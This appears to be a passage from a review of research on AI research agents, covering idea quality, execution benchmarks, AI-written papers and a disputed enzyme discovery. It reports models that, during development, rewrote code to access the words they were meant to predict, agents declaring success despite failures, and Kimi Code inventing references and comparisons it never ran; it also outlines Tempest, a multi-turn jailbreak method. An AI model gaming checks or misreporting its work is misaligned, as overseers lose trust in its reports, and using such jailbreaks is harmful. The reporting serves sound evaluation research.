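In the closest thing to a rerun, Yu and colleagues gave the 2024 idea generator a newer model, GPT-5.4, and compared it with four other ways of producing ideas. A panel of language models rated its ideas the most original and the least feasible of the five. The 2024 reviewers had leaned the same way about the original version. But nobody carried out these new ideas, and model judges may be misled by the same qualities that mislead human readers.

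In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. Eleven experts then scored 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half drawn from papers that people published in 2026, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the experts rated the AI proposals' chance of success at 50 and the human papers' at 71. The scores for presentation were much closer, at 58 for the AI proposals and 62.5 for the human papers. Even the proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored higher than the human papers on soundness and contribution, scored lower on feasibility and expected success.

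In the Stanford experiment, reviewers had expected the AI ideas to work better. The opposite result in *IdeaTaste* may have more to do with the comparison group than with the models. Its human documents came from projects that someone had already finished and thought worth publishing, so the weakest ideas had dropped out, whereas nobody had tested the AI proposals. Any prejudice against AI work could also have affected the scores, because its reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, although they also suspected 39% of the human papers. Most of the six models were small or low-cost versions, so the strongest models of 2026 remain untested.

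*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) tried to measure how much of the weakness of AI-generated economics papers comes from their ideas. It compared 912 papers produced entirely by AI systems with 41 human papers from two leading journals. One model summarized each paper's idea in a paragraph without results, and two others, trained on past publication decisions, estimated the probability that the idea was exceptional. The estimates averaged 47.1% for human papers and 16.5% for AI papers. Another model scored execution from 1 to 5, giving human papers an average of 4.38 and AI papers 3.84. The gap was 2.23 times the usual spread among papers for ideas and 0.90 times for execution. Li concludes that ideas account for about 71% of the difference in quality.

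That percentage depends on how precisely each grader measures, because it equals 2.23 divided by the sum of the two gaps. A less consistent execution grader would make the execution gap look smaller and the share due to ideas larger. The idea graders were also trained to predict the prestige of the journal an idea would appear in, and every human paper in the sample came from a prestigious journal. The finding fits the view that ideas are the weaker part, but no person judged either the ideas or the execution.

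### How widely the ideas spread

Average scores treat every idea separately, so they don't measure how much the ideas repeat one another. Repetition matters because a laboratory that relies on a model for ideas will want hundreds of them, and a hundred versions of one idea are worth little more than one. About 95% of the ideas from the 2024 program were near-duplicates.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared whole collections of ideas. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. Nine models each read the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and proposed an idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the ideas, including its own, by why the work was needed and how it would proceed.

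Only 12.1% of the human ideas started from the claim that separate methods or bodies of literature needed connecting, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. When Chen and colleagues summarized each idea from two of the models in one sentence, the main verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of the summaries, compared with 2.35% for human ideas. People more often replaced one faulty component or separated two things that earlier work had mixed. The remedy in the tomato project, for example, separates the leaf from the soil. A typical model proposal might instead combine leaf photographs, soil maps and weather records in one system.

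Longer reasoning made the models' ideas narrower. When Chen and colleagues had the models reason at length before answering, the share of connecting ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for the small model Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving the models summaries of the full papers instead of the abstracts did not help either. Asking a second model may not add much variety, since the ideas these two models drew from the same papers resembled each other more than they resembled the human idea.

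However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Thousands of research groups produced the human ideas, and a single researcher who had to write 11,683 proposals would fall into habits too. The human ideas also came from finished papers, after experiments had refined them.

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) studied complete agent systems and found a smaller difference. They collected 219,655 ideas from five agent programs, each running on five models, across 12 scientific fields. They converted every idea into a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, then measured the average distance between ideas in the same research area. The average was 0.554 for AI ideas, 7.5% less than the 0.599 for human papers. The difference appeared with every agent program and every model, even though the instructions asked for novelty. Four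 of the models were fairly small open ones, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range, at 0.518.

The agents also stayed closer to their five starting papers than later human papers did, with an average distance of 0.322 against 0.410. This is weaker evidence, because the human papers only had to cite one of the five, possibly in passing. How the ideas differed from the starting papers is more telling, since 90.4% of them used a new method but only 10.5% posed a new question.

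These new methods are seldom the ones researchers go on to use. Zhong and colleagues found that AI proposals agreed with human papers from 2026 about 18% as often as the human papers agreed with one another. The proposals matched the papers far more often on the problem than on the approach. Similarly, in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), the best AI idea for each human paper matched 42% of the checklist items about the problem but only 12% of those about the method.

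One example in *IdeaTaste* concerns large models that keep many of their components in slow memory and lose time fetching them. A human paper retrained the part of the model that chooses components to favour those it had just used. An AI proposal left the model unchanged and added software to predict which components it would need next. Both approaches are reasonable, but the reviewers doubted that AI ideas without a human counterpart were missed opportunities. They put the chance of success at 47 for these proposals and at 54 for those with a counterpart. Matching human ideas is still a poor measure of quality, because Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings.

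### Which parts of ideation help?

The same model might produce more varied or more successful ideas with a better procedure. Yu and colleagues divided idea generation into grounding, iterating and tracing to find out which steps matter. In their system, CAR, grounding means extracting a map of problems, methods and results from up to 20 papers. An agent then iterates on the idea over several rounds, using four operations whose names come from theories of creativity. One, "bisociate", links two unconnected concepts through a new third one. Tracing records every operation and the earlier work that the proposal cites as its basis.

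Yu and colleagues compared the full system with nine reduced versions on 40 topics, using two models to generate ideas and a panel of other models to rate the novelty of the methods out of 10. The full system scored higher than a version that proposed an idea in one step, by 0.40 points with GPT-5.4 and 0.36 points with GLM-5.2. None of the differences in novelty scores remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With GPT-5.4, free revision over several rounds did as well as revision with the four operations. These results weakly support letting an agent develop its ideas in rounds, and they give almost no reason to prescribe the operations.

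The results after execution were more favourable. Yu and colleagues gave CAR's ideas to The AI Scientist-v2's experiment agent, which also carried out that system's own ideas. On eight machine-learning tasks, CAR's ideas won 75.0% of their comparisons with rival AI methods, and The AI Scientist-v2's ideas won 56.2%. The average improvements were much closer, at 0.167 and 0.160 on the benchmark's scale. On nine biomedical tasks, CAR won 64.8% of its comparisons, behind a human reference at 72.2%.

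Some of these scores may not reflect the proposed ideas. In one of the machine-learning tasks, Yu and colleagues could not find CAR's proposed training method in the agent's saved code. Similarly, the trace shows which operations the agent performed and which sources it named, but the final proposal may not depend on them.

### Running every idea and feeding back the results

If ratings of untested ideas are unreliable, one remedy is to test every idea and use the results to guide the next ones. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that does this without people. A language model proposes ideas in plain words, a model turns each one into changes to an existing program, and a cluster of computers runs the modified programs in parallel.

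The system worked on two tasks. The first was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems within a fixed time. The starting program reached 48.0% accuracy using GRPO, a common method in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns from the attempts that beat the group's average. The second was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, with a starting program that took 35.9 minutes.

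The search ran in rounds of 50 ideas for the mathematics problem and 80 for the speedrun. After the first round, the model wrote half of its new ideas by varying and combining earlier ones that had beaten the starting program, and the other half had to differ from what it had already tried. Later rounds shifted towards variations. Within ten rounds, the best accuracy rose to 69.4% and the best training time fell to 19.7 minutes. Feedback contributed to these gains. In a test with GPT-5 on the speedrun, three rounds of search produced better ideas than generating the same number without feedback.

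The best student in a Stanford graduate course had reached 68.8% on the same mathematics assignment. Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced the winning recipe in an early round. It dropped two standard corrections from the training method, which happened to work better on this task, and then tuned the settings precisely. On the speedrun, the system fell far short of the human record, which was 2.1 minutes in December 2025. The search made the starting program 1.8 times faster, while human contributors made it 17 times faster. The contributors had many months, however, and could build on one another's work.

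Of the three models tested, only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas as the rounds went on. The other two soon stopped improving.

The researchers also tried to train a model to generate better ideas. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Each idea's reward was its measured performance, or zero if it failed to run. On the mathematics problem, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training, but the best idea in each round did not get better.

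This happens because the training optimised the average reward, while research depends mostly on the best result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe idea always gives 50% accuracy, while a bold one fails to run nine times out of ten and otherwise gives 70%. If a failed run scores zero, the average reward is 0.50 for the safe idea and 0.07 for the bold one, so training steers the model towards safe ideas. But someone who runs 50 different bold ideas has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one that reaches 70%.

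The model's behaviour fits this account. Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, and the model's reasoning grew shorter during training. Versions of two simple changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start of the speedrun training and 119 of 128 by the end. One change replaced a standard component with a similar one, and the other averaged several saved copies of a model. The researchers briefly tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear gains and stopped early.

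Execution-grounded search avoids the problem that the Stanford reviewers had, because nobody needs to predict which ideas will work, but only where tests need few resources and a single number defines success. That number also has to be hard to improve by cheating. During early development, models several times changed the program in ways that gave it access to the words it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to lock the evaluation. An idea that works on a small model also may not help a large one, which the experiments did not test.

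The experiments also do not measure the ideation-execution gap for these newer models, because no expert rated the ideas before the runs and no human ideas went through the same system. The feedback depends on both the quality of the idea and the skill of the model that writes the code. On the mathematics problem, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas produced a valid result when Sonnet wrote the code itself, but only 42% of the same ideas did when GPT-5 wrote it. The reinforcement learning treated every failed run as a bad idea, even when the fault was in the code.

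## How well do agents carry out an idea they are given?

Tests that give an agent an idea usually use one that people have already made work, so failures are mostly due to execution. In 2025, agents usually fell far short of the human result, even with detailed instructions. The strongest models of late 2026 can beat expert code on some programming tasks, but they seldom reproduce a whole scientific paper.

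### What the agent receives

Supplied-idea tests differ in how much of the work the evaluator has already done. For the tomato project, the evaluator could give the agent the researcher's finished paper and have it write all the code. If the evaluator gave it only one sentence about pasting leaves onto other backgrounds, the agent would also have to design the experiments. The evaluator could also provide pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-English that spells out each step, or the researcher's program with one function missing, such as the one that cuts out the leaves.

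Many tests combine conception and execution. *EXP-Bench* (2025), for example, supplies a research question, a high-level description of the method and some starter code, but leaves the agent to design the experiment.

### The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns the first 21 records of the NanoGPT speedrun into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent starts with the program that held one record and tries to match the speed of the next. The benchmark omits one record because its speed-up came only from a software upgrade.

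The agent may also receive hints about what the next record-holder changed. The three formats are pseudocode, a short text, and a "mini-paper" written like a research article. A model drafted the hints, and people checked them. The agent then tries up to 20 versions of the program, running each for up to an hour. Zhao and colleagues tested four models with five ways of organising the search.

The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

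fraction recovered = (previous record's time − agent's time) ÷ (previous record's time − next record's time)

Suppose the previous record was 10 minutes and the next was 8. An agent that reaches 9.5 minutes has recovered a quarter of the speed-up, and one that changes nothing scores zero.

The model o3-mini generally did best when it had hints. Its results varied with the search method:

| Hint given to o3-mini | Share of the human speed-up recovered |
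|---|---|
| None | At most 20% |
| Mini-paper | 12–25% |
| Short text | 16–26% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| All three | 24–46% |

The model, starting program and computing budget are the same at every hint level, so the difference in results shows how much of the shortfall came from not knowing what to change. With all three hints, o3-mini recovered at most 46%. If it recovered 20% without hints, the hints removed 26 of the 80 missing percentage points, or about a third. If it recovered nothing without hints, they removed 46 of 100. Missing knowledge therefore explains roughly a third to a half of the shortfall, and poor execution the rest.

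Even that probably overstates the importance of the key idea. The short text already describes the change, yet it helped far less than the pseudocode, so most of the pseudocode's benefit must have come from detailed design, which is part of execution.

Hints can also make results worse. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with any single hint than with none, perhaps because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. One record relied on FlexAttention, which may have been too new for the models to know. When Zhao and colleagues added documentation for it, o3-mini's score on that record fell from 10% to 6%.

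A hint can also help for reasons unrelated to its content. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tested this with agents that could ask a second model for ideas. Agents that received empty replies performed about as well as agents with no help. General encouragement improved results slightly, probably because the agents kept refining their work instead of stopping early. Without such a control, researchers running a hint experiment may attribute to the idea some of the improvement that came from persistence.

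Every task in the benchmark starts from working human code, which makes the tasks easier for agents. When o3-mini had to build on its own earlier programs instead, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third.

### Newer models with an expert's design

The models in that benchmark date from early 2025. AI systems have since set speedrun records. One of them, *Aster* (2026), cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining low-level code.

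*D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) better measures how much newer models need to be given an idea. In its 26 tasks, agents write fast GPU kernels, the programs that do the heavy calculations on a graphics chip. Each agent attempts a task once with only the specification and once with an expert's design as well, but never sees the expert's code.

The design has three levels of instruction. One task concerns Muon, the training rule invented in the speedrun, which repeatedly multiplies a large rectangular matrix, X, by smaller square ones. The first level supplies the key idea, which is that the program can combine several of the small matrices and multiply X only occasionally, because P₂(P₁X) equals (P₂P₁)X. The second level specifies which data to keep and when to refresh them, and the third covers how to run the steps efficiently on the chip.

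The scores measure speed relative to an early working version by Claude Fable 5. The experts' own code scores 2.33.

| Model | Without the design | With the design | Share of the gap to the experts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 | Already ahead |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 | 14% |

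Opus could execute nearly as well as the experts once it had their design. Kimi and GLM remained far behind with the same information, so most of their shortfall was in execution. Li and colleagues also gave the three strongest models one level of information at a time. On average, the first level, the key idea, produced the largest gain. In the 2025 speedrun tests, a plain description of the idea helped little. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that an idea helps an agent more when the agent can execute it well.

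GPT-6 Astra's lead over the experts calls for some caution, because the expert code comes largely from general-purpose software libraries, while the agents knew the exact workloads the benchmark would time.

In separate runs, each model wrote a design without any code, and an AI judge compared it with the expert's. Sol scored 72 out of 100 and Astra 73, although Astra's unaided kernels were twice as fast as Sol's. Sol seems to have known much of the expert's design already, but it still gained a great deal from receiving it. So some of what looks like missing knowledge may be a failure to use knowledge the model has.

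### From one missing function to a whole paper

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoExperiment, a benchmark that varies the amount of code instead of the hint. It uses four published machine-learning papers and 85 functions from their programs, averaging 26 lines each. The agent receives a paper without its numerical results, the program with one or more functions missing, and the commands that run the experiments. To pass, it must write the missing functions and get every result within 5% of the original program's.

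Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models scored close to zero. Much of this drop comes from compounding, since an agent with a 36.5% chance on each of two independent functions would get both right only 13% of the time. The agents were also held back by limits of 30 minutes and one dollar per attempt.

Giving agents the paper made little difference when only one function was missing. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the time with the paper and 34.1% without it. The surrounding code often showed what the function had to do. With four functions missing, agents without the paper failed every time. A test that removes very little code may therefore measure how well an agent completes programs and reveal almost nothing about whether it can work from a written idea.

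OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) requires agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from 2024 using the text, without any of the code. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 separately graded items. A model does the grading because human grading takes dozens of hours per paper. According to The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test*, the model agreed with human graders 83% of the time. The best agent of 2025, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an average score of 21.0%.

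Newer models score far higher on an easier version of the benchmark. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published scores of 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. In this version, the judge reads the code but nobody checks whether it reproduces the paper's results, so these scores cannot be compared with the 21.0%. Progress has still been fast, as Qwen's previous model, Qwen3.7-Max, scored 64.8% in the same comparison.

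Code can look complete and still depart from the paper. In *SA-Bench*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) split 30 papers from 2025 into 1,491 small claims about the method, such as the value of a setting or the order of two steps, and had a model check whether the agents' code followed each one. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a program built to turn papers into code, scored 0.301 out of 1. Agents did best on single numbers and worst on experimental protocols, where they had to get datasets, comparisons and measurements right together. Some models score around 90% on PaperBench, but none of them were tested on SA-Bench, and the two benchmarks use different papers and marking schemes, so it is unclear how much of the gap in scores reflects progress.

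Outside machine learning, complete reproductions are still rare. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sets 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics, where agents have to operate specialised simulation software. The evaluators delete the agent's outputs, run its whole procedure again and grade only what that second run produces. GPT-6 Astra, the best of ten models, earned 59% of the available credit on average, but it passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks. No model passed on 71 of the 93. In *PRBench* (March 2026), which has 30 physics tasks, the best system scored 34% and no agent completed a reproduction.

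In PaperBenchX, Astra earned 73% of the credit for building the scientific model, 69% for running it and 53% for validation, which means processing the results and showing that they support the claim. On one task, it got full marks for running a simulation of an optical component but 42% for validation. This weakness is partly in research judgement, because validation requires the agent to decide whether a plausible result is good evidence.

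### When the model has seen the paper before

Recall from training can also distort supplied-idea tests, biasing comparisons between hint levels in either direction. A model that has memorized the next record-holder's program may succeed without a hint, which makes the idea look less important than it is. A hint may also trigger recall of code from the training data, which can look like skilful execution.

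Zhao and colleagues list memorisation as a limitation, though the low scores suggest that it did not help much in 2025. The AutoExperiment result with one missing function is more ambiguous. Kim and colleagues attribute the agent's success without the paper to what it could infer from the other functions, but a model that remembered the public code would have produced the same pattern. The risk of memorisation has grown for PaperBench, because its papers were two years old when the models of 2026 were tested.

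PaperBenchX keeps 81 of its tasks private, which hides the marking criteria but not the papers. A cleaner test would use unpublished work, as Kirgis and colleagues did. An agent also can't surpass its source just by copying it. GPT-6 Astra's kernels, for example, were faster on average than the experts' code.

### Decisions that a written idea leaves open

An agent given a complete paper still has to make choices. Hu and colleagues note that scientists write papers to communicate findings, not to prescribe code, and that important details may be scattered across the main text and appendices. PaperBench adds a document of clarifications to each paper, according to *PaperBench*, Inspect Evals' guide to running the test.

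Some of these choices determine whether the experiment tests the idea fairly. Suppose an agent is told to paste tomato leaves onto backgrounds from other farms, but does this only for the diseased plants. The program may then learn that a cut edge means disease, and it will fail on new farms even though the researcher was right about the soil. To avoid this, the agent has to foresee the problem and paste healthy leaves onto other backgrounds too. That counts as detailed design, but it also requires a small new idea.

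*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) shows how much that extra idea can vary in size. Its agents estimate unknown quantities with a simulator, and in some tasks the simulator's physics is wrong. The model Astra looked for conditions in which the simulator was accurate and relied on data from those. The researchers described this strategy in one paragraph to three Claude 5.5 models to find out whether the models had failed to think of it or were unable to carry it out.

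In one task, a material property changed with temperature, and the strategy was simply to heat the sample gently. Opus and Sonnet solved it when given the one-paragraph hint. In another task, the simulator misrepresented a glued joint, and finding trustworthy data required reasoning about where in the object to look. The same hint did not help there, and neither did a different hint telling the models to be less certain of their estimates.

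By the patent-law standard, the paragraph was a nearly complete idea for the first task but only a research plan for the second. A low score on the second task is therefore partly a failure of conception, even though the evaluator supplied the idea.

These open decisions also affect marking. An agent may fill a gap differently from the original researchers but just as well, and a grader who looks for their exact method would mark it down. D2K-Bench's judge gives credit for correct alternatives. Scoring only the result, as the speedrunning benchmark does, avoids this problem, but an agent can then earn credit for a speed-up unrelated to the idea it received. In Zhao and colleagues' data, similarity to the human code never explained more than 27% of the variation in scores.

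## What does a paper written by an AI-scientist system show about its ideas?

An AI-scientist system has to find an idea as well as carry it out, but its papers are limited evidence of what AI can conceive. Readers can rarely tell from a finished paper how many other attempts failed or which choices people made, and the paper's account of the experiments may be wrong.

### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

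The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI and its academic partners, has two main versions. The 2024 version needs a template, a small working program that people wrote for one area of machine learning, such as training a small language model. The 2025 version, which produced the workshop papers, writes its own programs. In both versions, people supply something at every stage.

| Stage | What the system does | What people supply |
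|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Writes short proposals and rates their interest, novelty and feasibility | The topic; in 2024, also the template and some sample ideas |
| Novelty check | Searches a database of papers and drops ideas that look too similar | The search procedure |
| Experiments | Modifies the template (2024) or develops its own programs (2025) | Computing limits; for the workshop, a choice among the ideas |
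| Writing | Drafts the text, makes the figures and adds citations | The page layout and general instructions |
| Review | Scores the draft on a form like those that conferences use | The form; for the workshop, the final choice of manuscripts |

Whoever writes the template also influences the ideas. If the 2024 version received the tomato researcher's training program, it could easily propose a different training schedule. It would be much less likely to propose photographing more farms, because it could not test that idea by editing the program.

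The 2025 version replaces the template with a tree search. An agent writes several first programs, repairs those that crash, and writes variants of the most promising one. A model compares the results and chooses which branch to extend. The search begins with a basic working experiment, moves on to tuning and the main experiments, and ends with tests of which parts of the method matter. This gives the system more freedom but makes the origin of the final idea harder to trace, because a branch can do well after drifting from the original proposal.

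The novelty check is probably the weakest stage. It relies on a model recognising an existing method from search results, and Gupta and Pruthi found that models often fail at this when the method appears under another name.

### Three workshop manuscripts and a conference paper

The system's three manuscripts went to a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and the workshop's organisers had consented to the test. Only one passed the threshold, and the developers withdrew it before publication, as they had agreed.

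The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. If each manuscript has that chance, a team that submits three has a 97% chance of getting at least one accepted. Even if each had only a 30% chance, the team would get at least one accepted about two times in three. The developers themselves judged that none of their three manuscripts was good enough for the main conference.

The workshop also invited papers about methods that unexpectedly failed. The successful manuscript reported that an extra penalty during training, meant to help a network combine familiar parts in new ways, brought no clear improvement. Reviewers thought this failure was worth reporting, but their judgment is not evidence that the system can think of methods that work.

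In 2025, ACL, the main conference in natural language processing, accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, to its main programme, which takes about a fifth of submissions. The paper presents Tempest, a method for getting a language model to break its safety rules over a conversation. Tempest tries several messages at each turn and continues the conversations in which the model has begun to comply. An earlier method, Tree of Attacks, had already used tree search to find such messages, so the idea looks adapted on METR's provenance scale, as the ideas in many good papers by people are.

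People helped prepare Zochi's manuscript and took part in the rebuttal, where authors answer reviewers' criticisms. A good rebuttal can save a paper from rejection by explaining why a comparison was fair or what a strange result means. Such explanations take research judgement, so the acceptance reflects human judgement as well as Zochi's idea.

Luck also plays a large part in acceptance. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, gave about a tenth of their submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 23% of these papers, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a paper, and even weaker evidence about the system that wrote it.

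Readers also need to know how many ideas failed. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes six agents, each handling a different part of the research process, that worked on four ideas. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth became a published paper. Someone who saw only that paper would not know about the other three. The agents also tended to declare success despite obvious failures, so their reports would have been unreliable evidence of which ideas had worked.

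The paper appeared at Agents4Science 2025. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first conference with AI agents as both primary authors and reviewers. Acceptance there depended partly on AI reviewers' preferences.

Developers could make acceptance more informative by choosing a topic in advance and submitting a random sample of everything their system writes. Reviewers who had worked on the same question would also notice more, but few papers get such reviewers.

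### When reviewers can see the code

An ordinary reviewer has to take the reported experiments largely on trust. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much that matters with ResearchArena, a simple setup in which general-purpose agents carry out whole research projects. People supplied 13 fields of computer science, such as computer vision, and short guidelines for each stage. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, running models from early 2026, chose the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Each agent made three attempts per field, for a total of 117 papers.

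An automatic reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10. It gave an average of 5.59 to a sample of papers that ICLR accepted in 2025 and 5.34 to a sample that it rejected. By this measure, Claude Code's papers were on par with human submissions.

But the automatic reviewer could hardly tell accepted papers from rejected ones. Its scores for the two groups differed by 0.25 points, less than half the usual spread within either group. Human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52 points, although this overstates their advantage, because their scores had helped decide which papers were accepted. Zhang and colleagues also read the automatic reviews and turned each into a verdict. They counted 76% of the accepted human papers as acceptances, compared with 52% of the rejected human papers and 41% of Claude Code's papers.

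In a second round, the three agents reviewed all the papers with access to the code, results and logs. Claude Code's average score fell 0.85 points to 4.60, and Codex's fell 0.42 points to 4.51. This reduced Claude Code's lead from about half a point to 0.09.

Access to the code may not explain the whole drop in scores, because the reviewers and their instructions also changed. In a cleaner test, the same reviewers would have scored each paper both with and without the code. The human papers were reviewed only without the code, so nobody knows how many points they would have lost in the second kind of review.

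The inspection by people is stronger evidence. Two of the researchers examined each paper together with its files and recorded several kinds of fault:

| Share of papers with the fault | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text disagrees with the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Invented or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan or manuscript | 18% | 21% | 33% |

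If the results are invented, nobody has tested the idea, however good it may be. If the code leaves out part of the method, the experiment tests a different idea from the one in the paper. Kimi Code sometimes reported comparisons with methods it had never run, so its claims to outperform them had no basis.

Codex had few such problems, partly because it attempted less. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per project, compared with 13.2 for Kimi Code, and only 13% of its papers proposed a method. The reviewing agents rated Codex highest for reliability and Claude Code highest for novelty and significance, so which agent did best depends on whether an evaluator is judging ideas or the reliability of results.

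Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. They deliberately left novelty out of their human inspection because people can check a number against a file but often disagree about what is new. The novelty scores therefore come from AI reviewers, and there is reason to distrust such scores. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own recent papers, and automated evaluators agreed only weakly with their ratings. ResearchArena shows that many manuscripts overstated the evidence for their ideas, but the quality of the ideas themselves remains uncertain.

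### A claimed discovery in the DNA of viruses

A public dispute arose in September 2026 over who had the idea. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a system in bacteriophage DNA, with only "high-level direction" from the company's scientists.

The system centres on a previously identified reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The agents found a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the enzyme's gene. This layout resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

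In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports that people gave Claude one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. The agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to review. ART came from a side investigation, in which one agent was reading the raw DNA near an unusual enzyme and noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them.

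People therefore chose the family of enzymes, the database and the kind of finding they wanted. According to Anthropic, an agent noticed the pattern and decided it was worth pursuing. The equivalent in the tomato project would be telling an agent to look for anything odd in the misclassified photographs and getting back a report about reddish soil.

Human scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs, which suggests that the repeats have some use. They had not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knew what the system does.

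Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, one biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. By that standard, the agents had made an observation that might lead to a discovery. Anthropic pointed out that CRISPR also began as an unexplained row of repeats. However, its importance became clear only through later work.

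Other scientists disagreed about how much the people had contributed. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin as saying that such systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts". Finkelstein noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw a real change, because an agent had taken a broad direction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. These descriptions could both be accurate, since experts can narrow a search until most of what it turns up is interesting, and an agent can still be the first to see a particular pattern.

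However, it may not have been the first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his own unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, says Mestre's team had studied these enzymes for four years and had regularly used Anthropic's models for three. Recul adds that Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. He did not accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately, and said he could not prove a connection. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not trained on users' input, and that its biology team had no access to such records.

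If Anthropic is right, the agent may have formed the idea independently, even though Mestre had it first. It may instead have been recalling part of the answer if the model had somehow absorbed his findings. The agent's notes are some evidence of independence because they record a path from raw DNA to the repeats, but something in its training could still have made it look there.

Peer review of the preprint could not settle the matter, because the relevant evidence is in the prompts, the agents' logs, the training data and Mestre's dated drafts. A useful experiment would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his findings with Claude. If that model also picked out the repeats, a leak would not be needed to explain the result. If it missed them, that might just be because older models are weaker.

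### 936 agents in 35 laboratories

A far larger collection of AI-written papers appeared in November 2026. *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, describes 936 agents that wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks, mostly experiments on small and medium-sized language models. The agents belonged to 35 laboratories run by people. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), these operators set the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. Ahmad and colleagues released all the manuscripts, code, reviews and chat logs, so outsiders can examine the failures and the successes. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

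Researchers compared 202 agent studies with similar human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models, which were not shown the authors' names, rated the agent papers 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty on a ten-point scale. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints, so the claim in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) that the agents had produced more rigorous research than humans is too general.

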